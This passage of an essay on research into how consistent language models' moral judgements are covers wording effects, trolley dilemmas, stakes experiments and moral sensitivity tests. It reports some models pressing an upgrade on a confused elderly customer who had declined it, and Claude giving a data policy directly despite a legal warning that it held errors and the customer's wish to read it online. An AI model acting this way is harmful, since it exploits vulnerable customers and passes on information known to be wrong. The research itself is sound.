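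Reasoning didn't remove every bias. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost neutral on the ordinary test, with a score of −0.08. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model preferred the approving verdict by 0.42. More reasoning reduced this preference to 0.32 and then 0.22, while the ordinary score hardly changed. Comparing effort settings can also mislead, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of its calls at low effort.

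Huang then let the models state their decisions in their own words. Two other models converted the replies into verdicts and agreed 99.3% of the time. The verdicts also correlated well with numerical ratings that the tested models had given separately. Much of the instability therefore seems to arise when a model has to express a fairly stable leaning as yes or no. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had similarly found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' choices.

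*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Model | Trolley, "Should I?" | Trolley, "Is it permissible?" | Footbridge, "Should I?" | Footbridge, "Is it permissible?" |
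|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 97% | 5% | 9% |

The reasoning models were steadier on the trolley problem, but o3-mini was less steady than GPT-4o on the footbridge. When the prompt described the footbridge scene instead of just naming it, o3-mini's rate rose to 71% and o3's to 43%, while GPT-4o's stayed at zero.

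Refusals and evasive replies explain much of this variation. The wordings Himmelreich treats as equivalent also differ slightly in meaning, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o's rate on the first trolley question had been 30% nine days earlier, with the same wording and model version. Without repeated baseline runs, a researcher could easily mistake such drift for a response to wording.

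### Raising the stakes

The nearest real counterpart to the deposit example is *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), in which Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans varied relevant and irrelevant features together. In one of their three scenarios, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because they couldn't afford it. The researchers used five prices, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, and wrote the scenario in five ways. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

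Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth. The price hardly changed how often Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large recommended it. Across the three scenarios and nine models, 22 of the 27 combinations showed either little change or a fairly consistent trend as the stakes rose. But the measure counts a trend in either direction, so a model could score well even if its recommendations changed in the wrong direction.

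The irrelevant changes had large effects too. At each model's least stable point, different wordings of the same scenario produced rates 46 to 99 points apart. These are the worst of 15 cases for each model, so they don't show the effect of a typical rewording. Huang's results suggest that such large gaps may occur when a model is close to undecided, since the effect of words and positions was strongest there and vanished when the model leaned clearly one way. Claude's recommendation rate fell from 96% to 2%, so it must have crossed a point where it was close to undecided at some price.

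Some models instead fail to respond to relevant changes. The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, then changes the purchase to food for their children. With this change, people's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81.

Recognising a consideration is easier to test when it is separated from acting on it. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. The researchers then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories. The number of features the models listed often changed, but the content stayed much the same. This result is more hopeful than that of *Discerning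 What Matters* (2025), which tested whether models could pick out relevant features from noise. Stability can't show that the models chose the right features, so the researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people for that.

Fischer and Ravizza also require more reliability in recognising reasons than in acting on them. A model that lists the same features every time but changes its verdict with the wording would fit that pattern. The two experiments used different cases, so they can't show that any single model does both.

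Deciding which changes to a story are irrelevant takes moral judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes small additions to stories about personal conflicts, including hints that the narrator has behaved this way before. Two reviewers agreed that the core conflict stayed the same in all 100 stories they checked. But a history of similar behaviour may be a good reason to blame someone more, so a model that changes its verdict after such a hint isn't necessarily failing.

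### Stable answers and ownership

These experiments can show which considerations a model recognises and how they affect its conclusions, but not that the model treats a conclusion as its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes producing suitable moral judgements from being an agent with motives, responsibility and concern for others.

Steady behaviour can easily look like commitment, as another of Libert and colleagues' scenarios shows. A customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy, and the agent can answer directly or link to the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly almost every time, however sensitive the data, as a person who firmly believed in openness might. But in some runs it still answered directly even after the legal team warned that its documents contained errors and the customer asked to read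 the policy online. Someone committed to openness would have had good reason to stop, since giving out wrong information doesn't make a company more open.

Even a perfectly consistent model could lack ownership. Each of Huang's trials was a separate request, so agreement between them shows that the model has a stable disposition. It does not show that the model has made a commitment it would have to withdraw before contradicting it.
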